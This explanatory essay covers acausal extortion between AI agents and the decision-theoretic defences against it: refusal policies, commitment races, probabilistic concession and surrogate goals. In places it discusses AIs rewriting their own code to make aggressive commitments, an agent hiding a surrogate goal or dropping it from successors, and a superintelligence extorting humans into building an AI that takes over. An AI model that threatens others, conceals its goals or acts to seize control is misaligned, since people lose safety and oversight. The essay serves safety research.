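# Acausal Threats and Extortion Among AI Systems, and How Decision Theories Resist Them

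## How a threat could work without contact, and the case for refusing it

An acausal threat is a threat between two agents who have no contact. One agent predicts how the other would respond to a threat and chooses its own behaviour based on that prediction. The other works out by reasoning alone that the first has done this, and decides whether to give in. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and from discussions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Humans almost certainly cannot predict such a system well enough for the exchange to begin, but two superintelligent systems could perhaps predict each other. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), an organisation that studies how conflict involving advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, have asked which policies would protect the target. They worry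 most about threats that fail, because a threatener who carries one out may do enormous harm that benefits nobody.

### Threats, trade offers and warnings

A threat, or extortion, is a conditional plan to harm a target unless the target concedes something, even though carrying out the plan would leave the threatener worse off too. Whether an action counts as harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this baseline the "default option" and tentatively defines it as what an agent would do if it were simply maximising its own utility (the measure of how much it values an outcome). A threatener plans to leave the target worse off than the default would, whereas a trade offer, which is also conditional, would make both sides better off. Someone who gives a warning only describes what they would do by default. For example, a lender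 may tell a borrower that she will stop lending after one more missed payment because further loans would lose her money. This is a warning because she would stop lending anyway.

The rule "ignore threats, accept trades" is hard to derive from a decision theory because payoffs alone do not separate the two. As Baumann points out, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because if the target gives in and the threatener holds back, both do better than in the worst case. A theory that treats them differently therefore needs an account of the default, which can depend on history. Suppose an agent is doing something horrible and offers to stop in exchange for something. The offer is a trade if the agent does the horrible thing because it enjoys it, but extortion if it began in order to get something for stopping. An agent might also have cultivated the enjoyment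 long ago so that it could later make such an offer. Relying on defaults can also classify beneficial laws as extortion. A pure egoist would by default walk past someone in an emergency, so a law that punishes people for failing to help is technically extortion, even though the average person gains from it.

### Alice and Bob

Baumann's example is an ordinary threat between two parties in contact. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob in exchange for not pressing it.

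| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Paying costs Bob $1,000, and refusing costs him $10,000 if Alice then presses the button. His expected loss from refusing is $10,000 times the probability that she presses it, so he does better to pay if he thinks that probability is above one in ten.

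Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she needs a commitment, a binding choice of future behaviour, to make Bob believe her threat. With that commitment, if Bob pays with probability *p*, she gains $1,000 × *p* and loses $500 × (1 − *p*) on average, so she can expect a profit only if *p* is above one third. Baumann then gives Bob a counterthreat, a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 in total, and she can expect a profit only if *p* is above five sevenths.

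So whether it is worthwhile for Alice to make the threat, and for Bob to give in to it, depends on what each expects the other to do.

### Taking the contact away

Those expectations don't require a conversation. The *acausal trade* entry on LessWrong, the web forum that has hosted much of this debate, describes a friendly version in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may be unable to communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. In the hostile version, Alice and Bob could be AI systems in galaxies too far apart to exchange signals.

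Each must still be able to affect something that the other values. Bob might care how minds of a certain kind fare wherever they are, including in Alice's galaxy, and Alice might want structures of a certain kind built everywhere, including in Bob's. Alice must be able to predict Bob's policy, the rule that determines what he does in each situation he might face, because she will never see whether he built anything. Bob must be able to reason about Alice in enough detail to conclude that she mistreats those minds if she predicts that he will not build. Carrying out the threat must also require Alice to give up something she values. If she enjoyed the harm or lost nothing by it, she might do it whatever she expected of Bob, and his policy would give him no influence over her.

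Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, thinks agents could predict each other by writing short proofs or arguments about each other. Writers often imagine the prediction as a simulation, with Alice running a copy of Bob who is himself running a copy of Alice. Critch thinks this is the wrong picture, because nested simulations take a lot of computation and might never end. Short proofs do end and take less computation, so they would make the prediction condition easier to meet.

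Perfect prediction on both sides would not settle who wins. Baumann considers agents who can read each other's source code and finds two outcomes equally plausible at first sight. In one, Bob refuses to give in, and Alice foresees this and never makes the threat. In the other, Alice commits to carrying out the threat, and Bob foresees this and gives in.

### What the decision theories advise

Under causal decision theory, an agent compares its options by what each would cause. Faced with an ordinary credible threat, a causal Bob pays, because paying causes Alice not to press her button. But a causal Alice who cannot commit herself in advance will not press the button after a refusal, so Bob can safely refuse. Without contact, a causal Bob has no reason to pay, because nothing he does can change Alice's prediction. The exception is when Alice predicts by simulation, because a Bob who suspects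 that he is the simulation may reason that his choice does cause what she does next. In *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen argue that AI systems that follow causal decision theory would be open to acausal exploitation, so much so that even a system built to serve human values might in effect stop serving them.

An agent using evidential decision theory judges each option by what it should expect the world to be like if it chooses that option. Suppose Bob reasons this way and is unsure whether Alice threatens anyone. He can treat his own refusal as evidence that she doesn't, since she probably would have foreseen it and had no reason to start. If he is already certain that she has made the threat, refusing can't be evidence against it, and giving in looks better.

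Updateless decision theory removes that dependence. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation, even where breaking the policy would now pay. Functional decision theory, which the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put forward, reaches the same verdict on blackmail by a slightly different road. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure, wherever anyone runs or predicts it, gave one answer or the other. The argument for refusal has four premises:

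1. Alice makes a threat only if she expects to gain by it.
2. What she expects follows Bob's actual policy, so that she usually foresees refusal from a refuser and payment from a payer.
3. Bob should compare policies, and compare them from the standpoint he had before he knew whether anyone was threatening him.
4. Alice's mistakes are rare enough that refusing costs Bob less, over all the situations he might have met, than paying would.

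If all four hold, Bob should refuse, and should go on refusing when a credible threat is in front of him.

The example shows how rare the mistakes have to be. Suppose a refuser is threatened with probability *r* and a payer with probability *q*, and Alice always carries out her threat if refused. Refusing costs $10,000 × *r* on average and paying costs $1,000 × *q*, so refusing is cheaper only if *r* is less than a tenth of *q*. In general, *r*/*q* has to be smaller than the demand divided by the harm. The hardest threatener to refuse is therefore one who can do vast damage and asks for little. If a threatener commits to making threats regardless of the target's policy, *r* equals *q* and the argument for refusing fails. The next section discusses this possibility.

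The same standpoint gives an agent some reason not to make threats. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might reason that it was originally as likely to end up a target as a threatener. If its decision is strongly enough correlated with those of other agents, it may do best never to extort anyone, even when it is in a position to do so.

### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* against the idea that Bob should reason from a standpoint he no longer occupies. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but can err, and you will certainly never be in a similar position again, so refusing will not deter anyone else. Schwarz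 thinks you should clearly pay. Refusers are seldom blackmailed, but he considers this irrelevant once you are facing a blackmailer, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

This example is probably persuasive partly because of its numbers. If avoiding ruin is worth $10,000 to you and the blackmailer demands $1 from everyone who would pay, refusing is the better policy only if she mistakenly approaches fewer than one refuser in 10,000. If she approaches one in 1,000, refusing costs $10 on average and paying costs $1, so an updateless agent pays, as Schwarz would. If she demands $1,000 at the same error rate, the updateless agent refuses, because an average loss of $10 is less than $1,000. Schwarz still pays, because once he has been blackmailed, refusing would save him $1,000 but lose him $10,000.

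In the comments on Schwarz's post, a defender of refusal writing as artifax argued that if the blackmailer's predictions are never wrong, the situation Schwarz describes cannot arise, because she would never blackmail a refuser. If she is occasionally wrong, refusers are blackmailed so rarely that they still do better overall. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer, and he granted that purely selfish refusers often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how an agent came to face them. He admits that he cannot prove this from neutral premises, and thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot prove the opposite. Another commenter replied that the person facing the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of the agent in her prediction, whose answer determines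 whether she blackmails the real agent. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole life should consider which problems the agent will attract, though he adds that the engineer should not build a follower of functional decision theory in a world where somebody punishes such agents. He also suggests giving a causal agent enough pride that it would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than pay. Such an agent refuses because it wants to, and a blackmailer who can predict this stays away. The case for building AI systems that refuse therefore survives Schwarz's objection fairly well, but it lacks a finished theory to support it. Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose that a fixed mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and, as Schwarz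 complains, Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out probabilities under an impossible supposition.

### Why such threats probably fail against humans

The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, written by a moderator, reports that about once a month a new user arrives at LessWrong frightened by this idea or one like it. The moderator's answer relies largely on a 2014 statement by Yudkowsky.

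Yudkowsky first argues that the superintelligence would gain nothing by punishing anyone, because punishment would use up resources without changing the past. He concedes that this argument relies on causal decision theory, which he rejects, but he gives another that does not. The superintelligence does best if people believe the threat and comply while it spends nothing on carrying it out. It has a motive to follow through only if its targets can tell a superintelligence that would follow through from one that would not, and Yudkowsky thinks that nobody on Earth has that knowledge or could get it by trying. The moderator adds that working out a specific, conditional deal with such a mind would take an enormous brain, and that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count.

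A commenter asked why the superintelligence might not punish people anyway, if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. But people who cannot inspect it will believe the same things about it whether or not it punishes anyone, so actually punishing them gives them no further reason to comply. Another commenter accepted this argument for humans but still worried, because it stops applying once advanced AI systems exist and can examine one another. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his statement, writing that two AI agents with strong enough knowledge of each other might manage to cooperate with confidence where a human could not.

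### How well AI systems can predict one another

Researchers have begun to look for that kind of knowledge in language models. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Tim Chan, 2025) studies prediction in situations where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and where the agents can influence each other only acausally. In a comment on someone else's experiment, Chan explained why willingness to cooperate is not enough. Some recent models reason that a similar agent will probably choose as they do, and this seems to keep them from defecting against exact copies of themselves. But a model that cooperates merely because it expects other models to think the same way can be exploited by models that don't, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 had this weakness. Similarly, a target of threats that misjudged its counterpart could give in to a threatener who was never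 going to act.

The other results are mixed, and none tests exactly what Alice would need. *Can LLMs Coordinate?* reports an experiment in which five reasoning models from 2025 tried to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts without contact. GPT-5 did best, agreeing on average with 1.84 of the other four. The models did well on prompts such as naming a European capital, where Paris is the obvious choice, and worse on open-ended ones. Because the models shared a goal, predicting one another was easier than predicting an opponent would be.

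*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to Alice's task, although its predictor is a statistical method. After seeing a model's choices in only five to ten scenarios, the method accounted for about half of the variation in the model's behaviour in new ones (an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best), which is a lot from so little data. However, refusal protects Bob only if Alice's error rate with refusers is below the ratio of demand to harm, and R² does not measure that error rate.

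A model can also choose differently in the same situation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar another agent's reasoning was to their own, then had them choose whether to cooperate with it. Told that the similarity was 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in one sample after calculating that cooperating would earn it 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4. In another sample with the same similarity, it defected, arguing that both players would see defection as the dominant option.

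Models' stated views on decision theory are more consistent. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 of their answers. But training can change such views. The note describes training another model, Kimi K2.6, on games against copies of itself. In these games, each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The scoring rewarded defection, and afterwards Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, even in abstract discussion. If models act on the decision theory they endorse, a developer who trains models against one another could unintentionally cause a model that refuses ordinary threats to start giving in to them.

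## Commitment races and the dispute over updateless refusal

The argument for refusing threats fails if enough threateners commit to making threats before they know anything about their targets. The dispute over updateless refusal is largely about whether capable agents would do so.

### Why agents would want to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers what he calls consequentialists, agents that look only at the expected consequences of their present options and ignore how those options came about. A consequentialist will threaten anyone it expects to yield without retaliating. It will also yield to a credible threat, unless it worries enough about its reputation, because it doesn't care that the threatener created the situation on purpose. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what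 the other does.

The usual illustration of a commitment race is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but either would rather swerve than crash. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because only he can still prevent the crash. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

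For Kokotajlo, an agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which acts earlier in time. It can learn this by reasoning about the other as well as by watching it, so two AI systems in distant galaxies could still race. Each would have a reason to stop thinking early, because if it worked out that the other had made an aggressive commitment, it would want to yield. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, describes a version in which the AIs are in contact in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Each AI can bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can check the other's commitment until later. Both might bind their successors and only then discover that the demands add up to 120%.

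Kokotajlo also imagines two AIs that mean only to defend themselves. They think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

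Suppose the AIs are dividing ten units of a resource, and the second can use only five. Under the Nash solution, each gets five. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of its maximum, which is 6.67 for the first and 3.33 for the second. If the first demands 6.67 and the second demands five, each sees the other's demand as bullying, which both have committed to fight.

Kokotajlo does not say this outcome is likely. But he thinks AIs could make such commitments more easily than humans, by altering their own code, and would be tempted to make them too soon. Two AIs would be better off if both learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing earlier, when it knows less.

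This reasoning can even favour the weaker mind. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage. The better predictor will see the other side's commitments and have to respond to them, while the worse predictor can't see its opponent's. Yudkowsky takes conclusions like this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

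### Conceding some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into these races. He suggests that a target should give in sometimes, but rarely enough that the other side would have done better to ask for a fair deal. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) develops the idea for a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing.

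Suppose two players are splitting $10, and the proposer demands $6 when the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the responder accepts any offer, proposers have a reason to offer her less, but if she rejects everything below $5, she gets nothing from a proposer who thinks $4.99 is a fair offer. She can instead accept the $6 demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split, and she still gets $4 most of the time.

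The rule also applies to threats. Let *D* be what the demander gains if the target obeys, *c* what the demander loses if the target refuses, and *F* what the demander would gain from a fair deal. If the target concedes with probability *p*, the demander's expected gain is *p* × *D* − (1 − *p*) × *c*. This is less than *F* when *p* is below (*F* + *c*)/(*D* + *c*).

Mikhail Samin, who has argued that this rule would keep smart agents out of commitment races, applies it to Chicken. In his version, each driver loses 100 points in a crash. If only one swerves, the swerver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains nor loses. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 points on average, which he treats as the fair deal. For Alice and Bob, *F* is zero because Alice gains nothing if she makes no threat.

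| Case | *D* | *c* | *F* | Concede with probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $6 out of $10 | $6 | $0 | $5 | 5/6 |
| Samin's game of Chicken | 5 | 100 | 2 | 102/105, or about 97% |
| Alice's threat to Bob | $1,000 | $500 | $0 | 1/3 |

Following the rule does much more harm in some cases than in others. In Chicken, a driver who follows it crashes only about 3% of the time against someone committed to going straight. Bob, however, would refuse two times in three, and each time a committed Alice would destroy his $10,000. Once she has made the threat, he would lose about $7,000 on average, which is better than the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing but much worse than the $1,000 he would lose by paying. The rule therefore offers little protection against a threat like Alice's, which costs her little to carry out compared with what she demands.

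The target also has to know the payoffs. Suppose that pressing the button costs Alice $100, but Bob thinks it costs her $500. He then concedes a third of the time, and she can expect to gain about $267 by threatening him. Threateners would thus have a reason to exaggerate what their threats cost them. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to simply refuse.

People playing the $10 game behave a little like this. In figures that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted an even split 96% of the time and a $4 offer 79% of the time. A proposer who demanded $6 therefore earned $4.74 on average, slightly less than the $4.80 from offering an even split. But people who scored highly on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 offers 92% of the time, so demanding $6 from them earned $5.52 on average, compared with $4.95 for an even split.

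### Threateners can ignore the response too

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that a policy of this kind influences only opponents who respond to it. It would prevent conflict if nearly every capable agent adopted it, or if the other side always chose the best response to it, but he sees no good reason to count on either. Agents may start from different beliefs and learn from encounters with different opponents, so even very capable ones need not bargain in the same way. The target refuses to adjust to the demander to avoid being exploitable, and the demander can reason in the same way and make an unconditional demand, expecting most targets to comply.

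In the example of Alice and Bob, whether Bob should refuse depends on how common such demanders are. Suppose every threatener would threaten Bob if he always paid, but only a share *r* would threaten him whatever his policy. By the earlier calculation, *r* must then be below 10% for always refusing to be cheaper than paying. If he instead follows Yudkowsky's rule and concedes slightly less than a third of the time, he loses about $7,000 × *r*. This is less than the $1,000 cost of paying if *r* is below about 14%.

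Alice can also profit by committing to threaten targets without looking at their policies, as long as more than a third of them pay. Suppose she believes that 40% of targets pay, while Bob believes that only 5% of threateners act regardless of the target's policy. Given their beliefs, both are right to commit, Alice to threatening and Bob to refusing. Bob therefore refuses to pay, and Alice spends $500 to destroy all his money.

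DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are back in a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. Each has reason to dare if it expects the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations will be compatible. He argues that an agent with unusual values or beliefs could find aggressive demands worth the risk, though he doesn't expect such demands to be the norm, since more agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones.

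Yudkowsky would treat an opponent who has committed in advance like any other. If he believed somebody had designed a robot to reject everything below $9, he would offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. If he always offered $9, anyone could exploit him by turning themselves into such a robot. He would still accept an "unfair" harvest from a field, because nobody made the field to exploit him.

This policy removes the reward for becoming a robot, but it deters only agents who anticipate it. It also requires the target to tell a robot from a field. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, points out that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car. If agents yield to boulders but not to threats, threateners have an incentive to look like boulders.

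### Grounds for optimism, and Wei Dai's doubt

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle commitment races well, but he is less sure that developers will build such agents. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should choose the best response to whatever its opponent does. An AI might follow one of these accounts because its developers designed it that way or because it picked up the idea early on. By the time it could make itself wiser, it might already be in a commitment race.

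Kokotajlo is still optimistic overall. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a consequentialist, since consequentialists invite bullying. Most agents will not start out as consequentialists, because evolution or training will have given them some defences against exploitation. If many potential targets have such defences, aggressive commitments lead mainly to damaging fights, and other agents may join forces against the aggressor. An AI could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way of bargaining. Kokotajlo also draws some comfort from human societies. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a loved one, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

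Wei Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and is not convinced that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai does not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one, and Yudkowsky does not claim to know either. *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles. The rule also assumes a notion of fairness.

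Dai also doubts that human experience is reassuring. People often give in to threats, including empty ones, and AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might do no better. Human exploiters are limited by the need to keep their victims alive, working and reasonably content. A superintelligence could instead demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo accepts that this difference matters but still treats commitment races as one of his highest priorities. His reasons for optimism suggest that destructive commitments will be uncommon, but two agents with conflicting commitments would be enough to start a war.

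### Choosing a policy before learning more

Martín Soto, who has studied updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski, thinks an updateless agent faces a trade-off if it tries to escape the race by learning more before it acts. For example, a driver in a game of Chicken might plan to watch the other car and dare only if it swerves. If the other driver learns of this plan, he will dare, knowing that she will swerve. By letting her action depend on his, she has given him control over it. She could instead commit to daring whatever he does, but then they will crash if he has made the same commitment.

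Thinking poses the same difficulty, because even a rough guess about the other driver, or some elementary game theory, may make her want to yield. The longer she thinks before committing, the more bargaining power she may lose, but a quick commitment may rest on foolish beliefs. Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. That decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, so the other side could exploit it too.

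Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents afraid of information. An updateless agent reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. The only exception he allows is a perverse opponent who accepts a loss to punish the agent for knowing something. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn as much as it likes. But it still has to use its earlier beliefs to decide which of its later actions may depend on what it learns, and agents with different earlier beliefs will decide this differently.

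Soto's answer seems right. Yudkowsky's point ensures that one agent's choices fit together over time, but not that two agents' policies are compatible. Greater intelligence may not make them compatible either. Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which gets no easier as you improve because the copy improves too. He puts the probability below 50% that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness or reliably coordinate without falling into commitment races.

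### Repairing or delaying commitments

An agent that commits early may later think of a possibility it had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that the agent then estimate what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the start, and switch to the policy that would have been best given that probability.

For example, a driver commits to daring because she believes that the other driver can predict her and will swerve. Then she sees him dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever she does. With Samin's payoffs, her commitment was a mistake if the chance of meeting a crazy driver was above about 5.7%. If she decides that she should have put that chance at 10%, she swerves.

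This saves her from crashing into a crazy driver, but it lets a normal one exploit her. If he foresees that daring will make her think of crazy drivers, he will dare. She then loses 1 point, whereas she would have gained 5 if he had known that she would hold firm. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy by its improved beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and favours following the best policy. DiGiovanni thinks open-mindedness would help agents whose demands clashed only because one had never considered the other's idea of fairness. It would not help agents who knew about the alternatives and still chose to ignore each other's demands.

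A proposal called the boomerang protocol would instead delay when commitments become binding. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and each commitment would stay tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ended, the agent would secretly record whether it was keeping or withdrawing the commitment. It could make this decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment became final first.

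Suppose Alice registers a commitment to dare, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Bob can then record that he will withdraw his commitment if Alice does not withdraw hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves. A further rule would let them negotiate a better outcome, such as one where both stop and Bob pays Alice and publicly admits defeat.

The delay would help most when agents need time to notice that their commitments clash. But Bob could still choose to dare because he hopes Alice will lose her nerve or wants a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol also works only if agents find it hard to make commitments anywhere else, a condition its designer considers the biggest obstacle. It does not help against acausal threats, because agents without contact have no shared register.

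*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, proposes an approach that requires no contact between the agents. Each agent should choose its commitment before it simulates the other, so that no threat can influence the choice. It can take its time, because it decides when to run the simulation. If the two agents' demands overlap, each punishes the other in proportion to the overlap.

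In the worked example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%, so both end up with 47%. Larger overlaps between demands do far more damage. Under the same rule, DiGiovanni's two AIs, each demanding 60%, would keep 20% each, and two agents demanding two thirds each would destroy the whole pie.

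Within days, the proposal's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent who made an unconditional demand without foreseeing the exception. This seems to have no downside, because it avoids a fight and can't encourage such demands, since anyone who foresaw the exception is excluded. But if agents adopt it, those who commit in ignorance win, and the race may start again. The author still thinks that proportionate punishment could stop a small overlap from ending in disaster. With a similar aim, DiGiovanni recommends safe Pareto improvements, which would limit the harm from failed bargaining without requiring both sides to agree on what is fair.

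## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to a harmless target

Some threateners may carry out their threats however well an agent responds. To make this harmless, someone can give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that they hope threateners will target instead of what the agent's owner values. If a threatener thwarts the surrogate goal, the owner loses nothing. Surrogate goals are the original example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were.

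### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann, who heard the idea from him, coined the term in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Baumann imagines an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so others can extort money from it by threatening to kill it. The agent gives itself a strong new desire that nobody ever make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If all goes well, extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent may still pay them, but if it refuses, at worst they will make a useless platinum sphere.

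Yudkowsky (2017) independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He worries that an AI with a full description of human values also has a description of their worst violation, which an extortionist could threaten. He imagines adding a clause to the AI's goals that makes the appearance of a particular string of characters on a piece of paper the worst possible event. But he thinks this would fail. The AI would realise that anyone who printed the string would do so only because the AI minded, so it would have a reason to leave the clause out of any successor it built.

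Baumann accepts that an agent might want to drop its surrogate goal, or adopt another surrogate to protect the platinum sphere. He suggests that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he admits it is unclear how to build this in. An updateless agent would not need to change its goals. It would take threats against the sphere seriously because doing so was the best policy to adopt in advance. This second answer is more convincing, but it relies on a decision theory that nobody has fully worked out.

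### Why the threatener can switch at no cost

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Bob has an AI agent that makes some of his business decisions. Alice's default threat, the one she would make if Bob had no surrogate goal, is to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he would about her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can therefore make a surrogate threat to burn $100 unless Bob leaves.

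If the agent is equally likely to concede to either threat, Alice loses nothing by switching, because she has the same chance of driving Bob out of the market and following through still costs her $100. Bob gives up the market no more often than before, and his business is unharmed if his agent refuses and Alice burns her money.

In the earlier example of Alice's $500 button, Bob's agent might give in to her $1,000 demand a third of the time. Bob would then lose about $7,000 on average if she threatened to press the button, but only about $333 if she threatened to burn $500 instead.

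The agent has to give in equally often to both threats because a difference in either direction causes trouble. If it gives in to the button threat 50% of the time but to the burning threat only 30% of the time, Alice expects to gain $250 from the first and lose $50 from the second, so she keeps using the button. If it gives in to the button threat 30% of the time and to the burning threat 40% of the time, Alice will switch, but she now expects to gain $100 from threatening an agent that was previously not worth threatening.

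Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal does not make Alice worse off, so it gives her no reason to punish Bob for adopting it. Oesterheld and colleagues add that Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. But a surrogate goal does not stop extortion, and Bob can keep losing money. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and then adding other defences. If a threatener punishes the agent for refusing to give in, the punishment should then fall on the harmless target.

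### Concession equivalence

If both threats work equally well, Alice is indifferent between them and might still choose the adverts. Bob could have his agent give in to default threats less often, but this would also change how it treats a threatener who never noticed the surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni describes another solution, which makes the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the same effect. He calls a policy *α*-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener *α* times as much to carry out. If *α* is 1.01, Bob's agent treats a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $101 on adverts. Alice then slightly prefers threatening to burn money. She may also demand very slightly more, so Bob's bargaining position gets a little worse. Bob's agent can follow this policy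 without disliking burning money.

A larger *α* can compensate Alice for the risk that the policy is a bluff. Suppose Bob's agent gives in half the time when she threatens to press her $500 button, so she expects to gain $250. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent would ignore a threat to burn money, so a threat to burn $500 would be worth only $175 to her. She would switch only if burning about $364 or less were as persuasive as the $500 button, which requires an *α* of at least 1.375.

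### What else has to go right

Alice must know about the surrogate goal and believe that the agent really has it. If she thinks the goal is a trick, she will threaten what Bob really values. Baumann points out that this is no worse for the target than having no surrogate goal, since the agent still responds to such threats as it did before. But once an agent has adopted a surrogate goal, it has an incentive to hide the goal, because anyone who learns of it can threaten it. Announcing the goal is therefore easier before adopting it. An AI could also have the goal from the start, and a threatener able to simulate the AI could check that it does.

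The agent must also not waste effort on its surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Platinum spheres of exactly the right size hardly ever occur naturally, so an agent that dislikes them can usually ignore them. Baumann thinks it would be even better if the agent started to care about the surrogate goal only once somebody threatened it. The agent would then need a reliable way to recognise threats and tell them apart from offers of trade.

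The surrogate should be separate from the original goal, so that a threatener can't attack both with one action. An agent that feared for its life and adopted "prevent murder" as its surrogate would gain nothing, because a death threat targets both. Even with separate goals, an extortionist might threaten both to make a bigger threat. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere. The extortionist could then increase the threat by threatening to make a bigger sphere.

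Baumann also wants threats against the surrogate to stay about as attractive as threats against the original goal when circumstances change. This is difficult because a new source of platinum could make spheres cheap, and a shortage could make them unaffordable. Similar problems arise when several agents share a goal. A threat to kill someone puts pressure on their whole family, but if each relative has chosen a different surrogate, a threat to make one sphere affects only one of them. An extortionist who wants to pressure them all may therefore prefer the death threat. The relatives would do better to coordinate their surrogates, but each might gain by choosing a different one that attracts fewer threats.

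### Hidden costs and hidden goals

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) raises two further problems. One is that a threatener may know her own costs better than the target does. Suppose Bob believes that pressing the button would cost Alice $500, so he makes his agent treat it like a threat to burn $500. If pressing it costs her only $300, she will still threaten to do it.

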